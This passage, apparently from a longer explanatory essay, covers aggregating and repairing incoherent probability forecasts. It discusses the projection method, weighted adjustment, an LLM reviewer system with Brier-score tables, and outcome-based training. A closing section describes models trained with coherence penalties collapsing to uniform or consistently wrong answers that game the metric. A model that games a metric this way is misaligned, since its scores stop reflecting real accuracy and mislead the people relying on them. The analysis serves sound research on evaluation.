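Each judge is coherent, but the simple averages make "*E* and *F*" more likely than *F*. The last column shows the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared change from all six forecasts. The paper credits this method to Osherson and Vardi, who called it the coherent approximation principle. When all the judges are coherent and answer every question, the method gives the same result as simple averaging.

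Exact projection can be as hard as testing coherence, which is impractical for a panel of hundreds of judges and thousands of events. But people usually forecast simple events, such as combinations of two or three things, so the paper's algorithm repairs one small group of answers at a time and cycles through the groups repeatedly. No step moves the answers farther from any list that satisfies all the groups. The outcomes in any possible world form such a list, so the total squared error cannot rise at any step, and stopping early never leaves it higher than it was at the start. As the example with the three bills showed, the final answers may still be incoherent as a whole.

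In 2008, Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor presented a general method of this kind in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. Simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Their method requires neither, so experts can skip events they know little about. In tests on real forecasts, it was fast and improved accuracy about as much as rival methods. The same approach would work for a log of answers from several language models, if someone has worked out how the questions are related. It would also give natural extension a coherent starting point when the original answers conflict.

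Plain projection gives every answer equal weight. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* gives more weight to judges who seem more credible. In the example with A, B and C, someone who trusts the answer to "B or C" twice as much as the others can count its squared change twice. The repair then moves that answer by 3 points and the other two by 6, giving 0.74, 0.64 and 0.38.

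The weights can be based on coherence. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* asks people several related questions and weights each person's forecast by how coherent their answers are. This method uses the correlation between coherence and accuracy, so it works even if coherence doesn't cause accuracy, as long as the more coherent forecasters in the group are also more accurate.

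### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues illustrate a limitation of projection with two questions about an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it worse. We can't tell from the two numbers alone which forecast deserves more trust, but the reasons behind them might help. For example, one forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on a general impression of the economy.

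Their system begins with GPT-5.1, which searches the web and gives a probability for each question, along with a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. A second, smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads this output for a cluster of related questions, about seven on average, and revises each forecast. The researchers trained the second model on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. They gave about equal weight to penalties for squared error on the original questions, contradictions within the cluster, and distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

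They tested the system on 1,587 questions published after the release of the model they trained. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, or by 9.3%. They also tried simpler methods and versions of their own system with one part removed:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in sum violations | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the contradiction penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
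| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, with the explanations but no training | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every constraint, without the explanations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection and the last method in the table both removed every contradiction, but projection made the forecasts more accurate, while the last method made them less accurate. In the last method, GPT-5.1 chose new probabilities that satisfied the constraints and fitted its own judgment. It could choose any point in the coherent set, but the theorem covers only the point nearest to the original forecasts.

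The explanations account for most of the gain in accuracy. Without them, the trained model did about as well as projection, which suggests that there was little more to learn from the numbers alone. The contradiction penalty made the forecasts much more coherent but had no significant effect on the Brier score. The related questions had no significant effect on the score either, since a version that read ten forecasts of the same question improved it by almost as much. The full system was clearly more coherent than the average of ten runs, but it was not significantly more accurate (*p* = 0.21).

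The experiment shows that a system can remove most contradictions without losing accuracy, but it gives little evidence that removing them caused the improvement in the forecasts.

### Training on outcomes

Training for accuracy can also make a model more coherent. Yuan and colleagues' model removed about half of the sum violations even when trained without the contradiction penalty.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found a similar effect in a model that saw no groups of related questions during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not for coherence. They then ran the fixed checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The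 arbitrage metric improved by 44% and the frequentist metric by 19%. The two improvements are closer than these percentages suggest, because the arbitrage metric grows roughly with the square of the frequentist metric, so a 19% drop in the frequentist metric corresponds to about a 34% drop in the arbitrage metric.

When a version of the Brier score was the only reward for the open-ended questions, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earned an average of 0.0025 points, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". Adding a full point for every correct answer raised that guess's average to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

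### Why coherence alone is a poor target

Dragonevskiy used pairs of answers to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge simple factual statements as true or false. Some runs added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. On new negation pairs, the median guaranteed profit was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it.

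But in two of the four runs with the penalty, the model's accuracy on short chains of reasoning fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy describes two ways this kind of training fails. A model can satisfy the trader by giving every statement a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with each other but no longer correspond to the truth. The training also rewarded the model for getting facts right, but this was not enough to keep its answers informative.

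In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty for statements the trader could bet on whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs met the preset standard for stability, and one of the other two missed it narrowly. The median profit on negation pairs was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on the facts, and accuracy on new facts was about the same (85% and 83%).

A further test separated the effects of the two penalties. The Brier penalty alone lowered the median profit on negation pairs to 0.118, so it accounted for part of the improvement there. It did not reduce contradictions between formats, which fell only when the trader was present. Penalizing incoherence can therefore reduce contradictions that remain when only individual answers are scored. However, when Dragonevskiy used the settings unchanged on a model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed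 again.

These failures occur because a coherence penalty is zero for every coherent set of answers, including the correct probabilities, a complete list of wrong answers held with certainty, and everything in between. By the projection theorem, an incoherent forecaster can improve by moving to the nearest coherent answers. But a model in training can move to any other coherent answers instead, and a fixed answer is often the easiest to learn.

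On the stock-return questions, a forecaster that ignored the past returns and gave each of the four ranges a 25% chance would have zero arbitrage profit, so it would rank ahead of all 15 models on coherence. Its Brier score would be 0.214 whatever the stocks did, close to the 0.216 of the least accurate model. If developers began to select models by arbitrage profit, the strong correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found could disappear.

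Paleka and colleagues give a similar warning about using their metrics in training. They suggest using an opponent that keeps generating new checks the model is likely to do badly on, which would make it harder for the model to learn particular checks. But an opponent that looks only for contradictions would still find nothing wrong with the 25% forecaster. Only a score that uses outcomes can penalize that forecaster, so training for coherence on questions about the distant future also requires questions that resolve sooner.
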